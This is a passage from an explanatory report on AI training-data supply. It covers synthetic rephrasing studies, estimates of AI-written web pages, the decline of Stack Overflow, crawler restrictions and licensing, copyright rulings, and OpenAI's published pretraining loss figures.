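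| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus rephrased low-quality pages | 48.6 |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus rephrased versions of the same pages | 49.2 |

Rephrasing the same pages helped more than doubling the supply of human text did. But the rephrasing model had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge that wasn't in the pages. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem for the continuations. The question-and-answer format may also have helped with the tests, although adding more natural conversational text produced only modest gains.

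*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tried to limit outside knowledge by rewarding the rephrasing model for staying faithful to the source. Whenever progress slowed, the researchers updated the rephrasing model to focus on material the main model hadn't learned yet. They trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text, or 0.8 to 4 billion tokens. Rephrasing provided 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition. The two larger models outperformed models trained on an equivalent amount of new human text.

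These gains are about as large as those Kim and colleagues got from regularisation and ensembles. Both approaches extract more from the same pages, so their gains may overlap. The datasets were thousands of times smaller than those used to train leading models.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a pretraining dataset of entirely synthetic text based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on synthetic data used software tools better than Google's FunctionGemma-270M, which had trained on 6 trillion tokens. This is impressive for such a small source, but the winning model was more than twice as large and the comparison covers only one skill.

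### What developers disclose

Some developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the 20-trillion-token mix behind Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in other languages and 0.8 trillion were code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn proportionally from the mix. If the mix included all the synthetic text, about 40 percent of it was synthetic, and the training run used about 10 trillion tokens of other text.

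Nvidia rephrased 2 trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC collection, and several recent models used hundreds of billions, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), which accompanies a public dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens. DatologyAI says the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5, among others, have also reported substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it.

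### Where new information can enter

A rephrased page can't contain more information about the world than the original page and the rephrasing model combined. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Rephrasing can still be useful because a model doesn't learn everything on a page from one version of it. For example, a model trained on a page that describes a river as starting in a certain lake may not learn to answer which river starts in that lake. A second version that mentions the lake first could help.

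New information about the world has to come from the source text, the checker or the selection of what to keep.

New source text matters most for current events. Once someone has published a description of a software change, a model can turn it into dozens of explanations and exercises. AI developers then need less new human writing, but someone still has to find out what changed and publish it.

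A checker can provide information that neither the page nor the model had. Running a piece of code, for example, shows whether it works. If the checker is another language model, it can add only the information it already has.

Selection also adds information, but usually not much. When a person picks the best of eight equally likely drafts, the choice conveys at most three bits (log₂ 8). That can be valuable if it separates a correct explanation from a wrong one, but it can't replace a witness's account of an event. Publishers may have corrected much of the AI text on the web or chosen it over other drafts, so it may be better training material than the raw output in the collapse experiments, though a spam site may publish everything its model writes.

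Knowledge from a larger model could explain some of the gains in the pretraining experiments. Kang and colleagues tested this by having models of different sizes do the rephrasing. An 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. This is encouraging for leading developers, who have no stronger model to learn from. However, the rephrasing model in all of Kang's experiments was larger than the model it helped to train, so the experiments don't show how well a frontier model could learn from text rephrased by an equal or weaker one.

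### How much of the web AI now writes

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026. They checked the pages for AI text with Open Pangram, a freely available detector. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35 percent did.

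The second figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. Those pages may differ from the rest of the web. But the result matches a separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, which used the Internet Archive and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35 percent of newly published websites.

The share may be higher for articles. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) reports that the company Graphite found AI now writes as many online articles as people do. Graphite also found that the AI share of new English-language articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

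The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives a higher figure for the web as a whole. It analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and, after correcting for detection errors, estimates that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. The overall share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. At the recent rate, it would reach half of all pages in a little over three years.

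Both studies found much more AI text on commercial sites than on government and university sites.

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 (English only, uncorrected) | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 (all languages, corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

### How detection errs

AI detectors sometimes flag human text and sometimes miss AI text. To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on pages crawled before 2022, when there was very little AI text online. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of those that combined English with another language. The false alarms often came from the same sites, probably because something in the page template set off the detector. To measure misses, the researchers ran Open Pangram on collections of known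 AI text, and it caught 72 percent of one English collection.

If a detector flags a share q of pages, has a false-alarm rate f and catches a share s of AI text, the true share is

(q − f) / (s − f)

Pew's detector flagged 10 percent of pages in July 2026 and about 1 percent before ChatGPT. If it caught 72 percent of AI text, the true share would be about 13 percent, still far below the 33 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages.

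Part of the gap comes from page length. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and this and other requirements removed 42 percent of the pages in the archive. Even if the same proportion of Pew's sample failed these requirements and none of those pages contained AI text, removing them would raise Pew's figure only from 13 percent to about 22 percent. The studies also extracted text differently, and Pew's lower false-alarm rate suggests that it used a stricter threshold, which would have missed more of the lightly edited text.

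Pew's 10 percent is probably too low because it makes no allowance for AI text that went undetected. Visokay and colleagues estimate 22.9 to 24.4 percent for the whole web, but this narrow range understates the uncertainty. Their second detector could barely distinguish human from AI text on web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of known AI text. That test used text from 2023 models and didn't include French, Spanish or Japanese, so the 17 percent figure for non-English pages is especially uncertain.

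Better detectors exist. Pangram's latest commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 as AI-written, and it caught 71 percent of the non-English AI text. But Pangram charges by the word, so checking trillions of tokens would be expensive.

Even an imperfect detector can remove much of the AI text from a training set. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 English pages contain AI text, and that a detector catches 72 percent of them and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of the human pages. Removing the flagged pages would take out 1,440 AI pages and 360 human ones, lowering the AI share from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

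Developers can also avoid some AI text by favouring sites that many other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages from the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent of those from the least connected. The less connected sites accounted for almost four fifths of the increase in AI text since 2021. But they include personal pages and the sites of small businesses and local organisations, which are often the only source of rare information. Removing them would therefore cause some of the same loss of rare cases as model collapse.

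The problem affects only newer text, since text collected before ChatGPT contains almost no AI writing. A rising share of AI-written pages doesn't by itself show that people are writing less, because many of those pages might not have existed without AI.

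## Whether people still publish and share new data

Programmers have almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow, long the main public site for programming help, and AI is the main reason. Evidence from other sites is mixed, and it does not show that people are publishing less across the web as a whole. Site owners have also restricted access to much of the best new text, and some now charge for it. People now ask AI models many questions in private chats that they once asked in public. The company that runs the model may be able to train on those chats, but its rivals can't.

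### Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT

Weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less able to replace. Two serve programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, and two are for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

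Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more Stack Overflow changed than the comparison sites did. For example, if posting falls by a third on one site and by 11 percent on the others, the first site has lost 25 percent relative to them (0.667 / 0.89 = 0.75). They estimate that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15 percent on average over the six months, and by about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average reduction was 10 percent, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

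The true effect was probably larger, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians also used ChatGPT. The comparison ends in mid-2023. By then, AI models were getting better at mathematics and becoming more widely available in Russia and China, so the four sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

They also tested whether ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions. They scored each post by its upvotes minus its downvotes after five weeks. If ChatGPT had replaced mostly bad questions, the share of posts with negative scores should have fallen, but it stayed flat. Votes are a crude measure, though, since a difficult question may get few votes because few readers understand it.

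Posting fell most for widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript. Models work best with these languages because their training data includes more code in them. This is further evidence that AI caused the decline, since general dissatisfaction with the site would probably have affected all languages about equally.

### The latest counts and the earlier decline

The fall continued past 25 percent. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database.

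| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The recent figures are approximate. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives a higher figure for that month than the 1,175 Cornelißen later found. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had more time to delete old questions than new ones, so the real decline is probably steeper than the table shows.

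The number of questions on Stack Overflow had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the only cause. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes growing criticism of the site's moderation from 2018, as newcomers struggled to post questions that moderators wouldn't close. Relations between the company and its volunteers were also poor. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025) examines a 2023 conflict in which moderators and contributors went on strike. A smaller site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain also declined, and *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) dates part of that decline to before AI assistants.

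From March 2014 to November 2022, the number of questions fell by about 7 percent a year. If that rate had continued, programmers would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026, or about 62,000 if the rate had doubled. They asked 969, so the older problems can explain only a modest part of the fall since 2022.

The timing also fits the spread of AI. In the surveys used in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. Bad moderation may still have made the fall worse, because people leave an unfriendly site more readily once they have an alternative. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no decline in Reddit's developer communities while Stack Overflow was losing users. They attribute the difference to stronger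 social ties on Reddit.

### Which questions disappeared

The number of easy questions fell fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about a third were basic and 15 percent were advanced. Three years after its release, 6.7 percent were basic and 53.8 percent were advanced. The code in the questions also became more complex, and the questions shifted from common topics toward rare ones.

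Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists. Questions about it have persisted as a share of all questions, but their number has fallen. The next table combines Han and colleagues' percentages with Cornelißen's monthly totals. It is approximate because the percentages come mainly from questions about Python.

| Difficulty | Questions in November 2022 | Questions in December 2025 | Fall |
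|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36,500 | 280 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 58,200 | 1,460 | 97% |
| Advanced | 16,400 | 2,240 | 86% |

Programmers also stopped posting most of their advanced questions. Even if every question still being posted by September 2026 had been advanced, the number of advanced questions would have been 94 percent lower than before ChatGPT.

Early evidence was more encouraging. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs replace coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li of the months after ChatGPT's release. Questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,700 a month. Gans predicted this effect, but it seems to have been temporary, probably because later models could answer many of the new questions too.

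Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community acknowledges that 64 percent of developers in its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, but adds that developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to check AI answers. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the counts, unless developers are asking the advanced questions somewhere else.

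The loss of Stack Overflow posts matters for AI training because these posts were often the first public explanation of a new fault, and search tools and synthetic data both depend on such explanations. The loss hardly affects the volume of training data. Stack Overflow had 58 million posts by mid-2023, which is about 17 billion tokens at an assumed 300 tokens per post, or 0.04 percent of what DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

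### Which contributors left

Studies disagree about whether newcomers or experts were more likely to leave. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting in the first six months fell least, in relative terms, among first-time posters.

| Author's earlier posts | Change relative to the comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

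Burtch and colleagues instead found that posts by new users fell sharply over much the same period. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it.

Later studies suggest that the site is losing both groups, in different ways. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University examined seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI gives the best answers, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed. Losing newcomers threatens a site slowly, because they would eventually replace those regulars.

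Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland found that experts were leaving Stack Overflow too. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. Less established users left first, but highly rated users left at an increasing rate. Ching attributes this to AI answers looking much like expert ones, so that expertise earns less recognition.

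The most active users also changed how they took part. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before ChatGPT with the year after, looking at people who had posted at least ten times in the first year. Those who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. Those who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. This second group's answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

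Some of the remaining activity is therefore AI writing posted under a human name, even though Stack Overflow banned such answers within days of ChatGPT's release. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) examines 9,573 regular authors who posted both before and after the release. Wording typical of AI became more common in their answers too, especially on sites with a lot of code, so post counts overstate how much new human writing the sites produce.

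In Sun's model, a fall in both the number of questions and the share that get answered is a sign that contributors are leaving. A commentary on the Chinese technology site ifanr reports that the share of Stack Overflow questions without an answer rose from 19.9 to 25.7 percent. That is consistent with contributors leaving, but the remaining questions are also harder, which would lower the answer rate even if nobody had left. A fair test would need to compare questions of equal difficulty.

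### Wikipedia, Reddit and news publishers

Wikipedia shows a milder version of the same effect. Kim, Vitale and colleagues cite a study in which page views and edits fell more for articles that closely matched ChatGPT's answers than for other articles. Views matter because Wikipedia's volunteers and donors start out as readers. *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* explains that the same concern arose years earlier, when search engines began to show facts from Wikipedia on their own pages. Visible links back to Wikipedia largely solved that problem, but the first chatbots left out such links.

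On Reddit, newcomers posted more in communities about factual topics after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because it helped them write, according to another study that Kim, Vitale and colleagues cite. Experts posted less in some communities with many loyal members. As training data, the newcomers' additional posts may not make up for the loss of expert posts, particularly if a model helped write the newcomers' posts.

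This evidence makes Stack Overflow look like an extreme case. Its questions are narrow and usually have a correct answer, and the person asking mainly wants working code. A chatbot can provide that, but it can't report what a hotel was like last week or give someone the company of other people with the same illness. People therefore still have reasons to post about their experiences, even when they no longer need to post questions about error messages.

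News publishers face a different problem, because they pay reporters to find new information and need readers to cover the cost. Google now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results. Dai and colleagues cite a 2026 field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which these summaries diverted traffic from the publishers whose articles they summarised. This is good evidence that publishers lose visits, but not that they do less reporting as a result. A publisher with many subscribers may hardly be affected, while one that depends on advertising may have to cut staff.

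### How sites restrict crawlers

A page can be public and still be off limits to AI developers. The oldest way to keep crawlers out is robots.txt, a text file that site owners have used since 1994. It lists crawlers by name, with the parts of the site each should avoid. To keep GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, out of the whole site, an owner adds a line with that name and a second line, "Disallow: /".

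A robots.txt file is only a request. Some crawlers check it first and comply, but nothing stops others from ignoring it or using a false name. The site owner also has to know which crawlers to list, so blocking GPTBot in 2023 did not block a crawler that another company launched in 2025.

The audit mentioned earlier, by the volunteer Data Provenance Initiative, found that by 2024 owners had restricted up to a third of the tokens in the best web sources. Restrictions were much rarer elsewhere, and covered only about 5 percent of all tokens in C4, one of the three training sets in the audit.

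If developers obeyed every restriction and lost a third of all the available text, they would run out less than six months sooner, because demand in Epoch AI's forecast grows 2.4-fold a year. The effect on quality and freshness is more serious, because sites with editors and regular updates are the most likely to block crawlers. The text that remains open is therefore older or worse on average. Shayne Longpre, who leads the initiative, told Nature in December 2024 that he strongly suspected a shortage was already affecting developers.

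Some owners would rather be paid than keep crawlers out. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, introduced a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. It works in four steps:

1. A crawler asks for a page and identifies itself with a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake than a name.
2. Cloudflare's server checks whether the owner lets that crawler in free, blocks it or charges it.
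3. If there is a charge, the server replies with the price and the web's standard code for "payment required", instead of the page.
4. The crawler can agree to the price and ask again. Cloudflare then sends the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the owner.

Unlike robots.txt, this system withholds the page, but it does little for small sites. If the price were a tenth of a cent a page, a developer could collect a billion pages for $1 million, which is cheap for a large AI company. A hobbyist with 500 pages would earn 50 cents from each full crawl. The owner could charge more, but a developer can do without one small site. Crawlers that fetch pages to answer users' questions could bring in more, because they return to a popular page many times.

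Demand for such systems is likely to grow. ifanr reports that Cloudflare expects AI traffic to reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so its forecast deserves some caution. But even much slower growth would leave site owners paying to serve far more pages to machines, without earning advertising revenue from those visits.

### Licensing deals and expert data

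Large publishers and platforms can negotiate directly with AI companies. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 stock-market filing that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same year that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI also agreed with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use the site's content in its models.

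These deals mostly buy access to text that people would have written anyway, but a second market pays people to produce new data. Yao Yi'an, writing in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), describes two companies in this market. Snorkel AI used to sell software for labelling data and now sells finished datasets to laboratories, technology companies and drug makers. Investors valued it at over $3.5 billion in 2026, three times as much as a year earlier, and its revenue had grown 18-fold. Mecka AI, which focuses less on text, recruits ordinary people to record themselves making coffee or repairing appliances, and sells the data to makers of humanoid robots. It raised $60 million at a valuation of $500 million, two years after its founding.

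Snorkel's work shows how experts can help build a dataset in little time, without labelling most of it themselves. To help a cancer centre find suitable patients for clinical trials, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records. They also labelled 3,200 real records by hand to test and improve the rules. Software then applied the rules to the rest, and the resulting system was right 93 percent of the time.

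Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion or more in a year on training environments. That figure is a better guide to developers' spending than valuations, which reflect what investors expect. If it is right, Anthropic was considering spending several times as much on new tasks as Reddit earned from all its licences.

With budgets of this size, AI companies could easily pay for the answers that volunteers no longer write. If questions on Stack Overflow had kept declining at the old rate, the site would now receive about a million a year. Paying an expert $50 to answer each one would cost $50 million a year. The questions would be harder to replace, because an expert writing training data doesn't know which fault thousands of programmers will run into next week. AI companies can learn that from their own users, which gives them an advantage over anyone who has to rely on public text.

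### Where US copyright law stands

How much developers have to pay depends partly on whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for the AI companies on the question of training, but for different reasons.

In the case against Anthropic, the judge held that the company could train on books it had bought, but that fair use did not cover books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Meta had also used pirated books, and the judge in its case ruled in its favour. But Dai and colleagues point out that this judge based the decision on the evidence before the court, so the writers who sued might have won with better evidence.

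Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books before legal fees. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. It compensates authors and publishers for past piracy and does not set a price for future training. Under the Anthropic ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book may owe nothing more.

On September 29, 2026, a US appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for using case summaries from Westlaw, an established legal research service, to train a competing legal search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), in *The Rio Times*, notes that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI. The decision therefore does not settle the cases against chatbot makers. Authors and news publishers, including *The New York Times*, still had suits pending against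 OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2026.

Even if AI companies won every fair use case, website owners could still restrict access to new text with passwords, technical blocks and contracts. Fair use can excuse copying, but it doesn't oblige a website to send its pages to a crawler. The rulings therefore matter most for text that developers already have or can buy cheaply, such as books. Developers may have to pay for access to this week's news or forum posts whichever side wins.

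### Conversations and agent logs as a new source

People who stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow now ask chatbots instead, and the companies that run them can keep the conversations. In 2024, OpenAI said that it generated about 100 billion words a day, according to Nature. That is nearly 50 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek's entire training set for V4.1-Flash.

Most of those words are synthetic text written by the model. But if users typed one word for every ten they received, they would still produce about 5 trillion tokens a year. Stack Overflow's 60,000 posts a week in 2022 came to about 1 billion tokens a year, again assuming 300 tokens a post. On these assumptions, users of one company's models were writing about 5,000 times as much.

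On Stack Overflow, several people could answer a question, others voted on the answers, and someone might add years later that a solution no longer worked. In a chatbot conversation, only one person sees the answer, and they often can't tell whether it is right. Many chats end without any sign of whether the advice helped. Many also repeat one another, because thousands of people ask the same thing.

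Logs from coding agents can be more informative than either. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running programs. Its log includes the original problem, each attempted fix, the error messages and the result of the final test. A forum answer usually leaves out failed attempts. The test result also adds information from outside the model. AI developers already use such data. Cursor, for example, trains on people's interactions with its coding model.

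The main limit on training with users' conversations and agents' work is permission. Consumer services commonly let the provider train on conversations unless the user opts out, but contracts with businesses usually forbid it. Agents do much of their most valuable work inside companies, so the provider may be unable to learn from it. Conversations also include details of health problems, family disputes and trade secrets. A model that memorised these could reveal them to strangers, so a developer has to remove private details or learn only from broad patterns.

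Private chatbot logs weaken the claim that the supply of new data is shrinking, but they don't refute it. A company can learn from them what people want to know and which answers worked. The logs are less likely to contain carefully argued explanations written for strangers, since a person talking to a chatbot has no reason to write one.

### Who gains and who loses

The clearest winners are companies with many users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that an early lead can grow, because a company with a popular model collects more conversations, uses them to improve the model and attracts still more users. Public data used to limit this advantage. When programmers answered questions on an open site, a new company could train on the same answers as OpenAI, but it can't train on OpenAI's chat logs.

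Smaller developers and university researchers lose the most because they have few users to learn from and can't afford large licences. "Academics will be most hit by these deals," Longpre told Nature. Researchers who study programming or language also lose a public record they could examine without a company's permission.

Users get quick answers from AI models, but people who later have the same problem may find no public solution. A good enough model can work out the solution again, so the loss is greatest for problems that models can't yet solve.

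Companies that use AI heavily are starting to build internal archives. Stack Overflow now sells Stack Internal, which collects a firm's knowledge and makes it available to employees and AI agents. This could preserve a lot of expertise that staff used to keep in their heads, but only for the firm that pays for the product.

Payment for text has mostly gone to its owners rather than to the people who wrote it for free. Reddit kept the money from its data licences, which it expected to bring in about $66 million in 2024. Split among its 73 million daily users, that would have been less than a dollar each. Stack Overflow's contributors have even less to bargain with, because they agreed to publish their answers under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Book authors have done better, since they own their copyrights and could sue together.

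Companies that buy expert data pay individuals, but they hire specialists for particular projects. Some of these specialists may be former volunteers, but a programmer who used to answer a few questions online over lunch is unlikely to be paid for doing the same today. Work done for an AI company also goes into a private dataset, so payment can restore one developer's supply of data without restoring the public supply.

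Stack Overflow has launched a test version of an exchange where AI agents can post solutions and check each other's work, in an attempt to restore some of the flow of new data. The exchange resembles Sun's proposal to publish what people solve privately with AI. If agents post only fixes they have tested, it could produce useful data without anyone writing a question. But it would depend on the companies behind those agents being willing to give rivals some of the information that now sets them apart.

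## Whether model progress has slowed

If developers were running short of useful text, each new round of pretraining should bring smaller improvements. The best public evidence suggests that progress has sped up instead. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from 2023 to late 2025 and then fell steeply in 2026, and scores on most general measures of ability have risen faster since 2024. But OpenAI measured its loss only on computer code, the general measures lean towards mathematics and programming, and much of the progress on them came from training after pretraining. A shortage of other kinds of text might therefore not show up in these figures.

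### OpenAI's loss figures

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining loss of their models, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published it for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards, and released OpenAI's figures as a first step. OpenAI tested each model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning, using the same held-out code from its own codebase.

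The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Level at which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
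| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The decline in loss was very uneven. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

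The factor of seven is uncertain, as METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on the method used to fit the trend. A straight line also fits the earlier period poorly. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years on the slower line. Most of the earlier period's improvement therefore came at its start, and the loss then stayed almost flat.

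Running out of good text would roughly explain the flat stretch after 2023, midway through which Sutskever made his remark about "peak data", but it doesn't fit GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from April 2026. OpenAI could therefore get well below GPT-4's loss in early 2025 by training a bigger model, and then went back to models with a higher loss, probably because they were cheaper to run. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, the flat stretch also contains few new pretraining runs, and loss can't fall while a company keeps reusing the same base model.

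### Anthropic's curve and the catch-up explanation

Anthropic's record suggests that the flat stretch was specific to OpenAI. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki with a loss curve for the company's models, which also shows loss falling over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's reading of the two curves, in which Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in the years before.

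The companies used different test data, so the two curves aren't directly comparable, but both companies can draw on the same public web. If training on its text had stopped improving models in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off as well.

One explanation for the difference is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's fit, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied two years of improvements together and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for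 leaving it out.

If OpenAI was catching up, the steep fall partly reflects a backlog and shouldn't continue at the same rate. The average fall from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in late 2026 is about 0.04 a year, a quarter of METR's recent rate but nearly twice the earlier one. The next set of figures should help to show whether the steep fall is continuing, because a model starting from 0.76 would reach 0.69 in about five months at the recent rate, about 21 months at the average rate and more than three years at the earlier rate.

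A supporter of the exhaustion argument could reply that the large runs failed for lack of good text, and that synthetic data later filled the gap. OpenAI doesn't publish what it trains on, so outsiders can't rule this out. Anthropic's steadier progress makes this explanation less likely, unless Anthropic solved the same problem earlier. If synthetic data did fill the gap, that would be strong evidence that developers can get around a shortage of human text.

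### Doubts about the test

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports this concern but doubts it. Every model had to predict the same code, so an unusual sample would affect all of them, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a sustained fall from one model to the next.

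Another weakness of using a small set of one company's code is that the newer models may have trained on more material like it, and on text from closer to the time when OpenAI's programmers wrote it. In the experiments on dated web crawls described earlier, loss rose with the gap in time between training and test text. If the test code is recent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were at a disadvantage because of their age, and some of the later improvement comes from fresher data. This would support the claim that old data loses value, but weaken the evidence for general progress in pretraining.

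OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict.

Suppose a body of code takes 10,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 9,000. If the new tokenizer needs only 9,500 tokens, an equally good model has the same total but a loss of 9,000/9,500, or 0.947, per token. It would look worse by 0.047, enough to cancel out more than two years of progress at METR's earlier rate. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, the flat stretch would be even weaker evidence of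 a data shortage, and the speed-up in 2026 would be less dramatic. Reporting the loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

The choice to measure loss on code matters most for the question of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, considers the figures good evidence that pretraining is still improving, and mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices behind such gains. Raising that share will probably lower a model's loss on code without making it any better at predicting novels or local news. Code is also unusually easy to supplement, because a model can write more of it and a program can check whether it runs. Loss on code can therefore fall even when good prose, recent reporting or text in smaller languages is scarce.

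### Better data or better models

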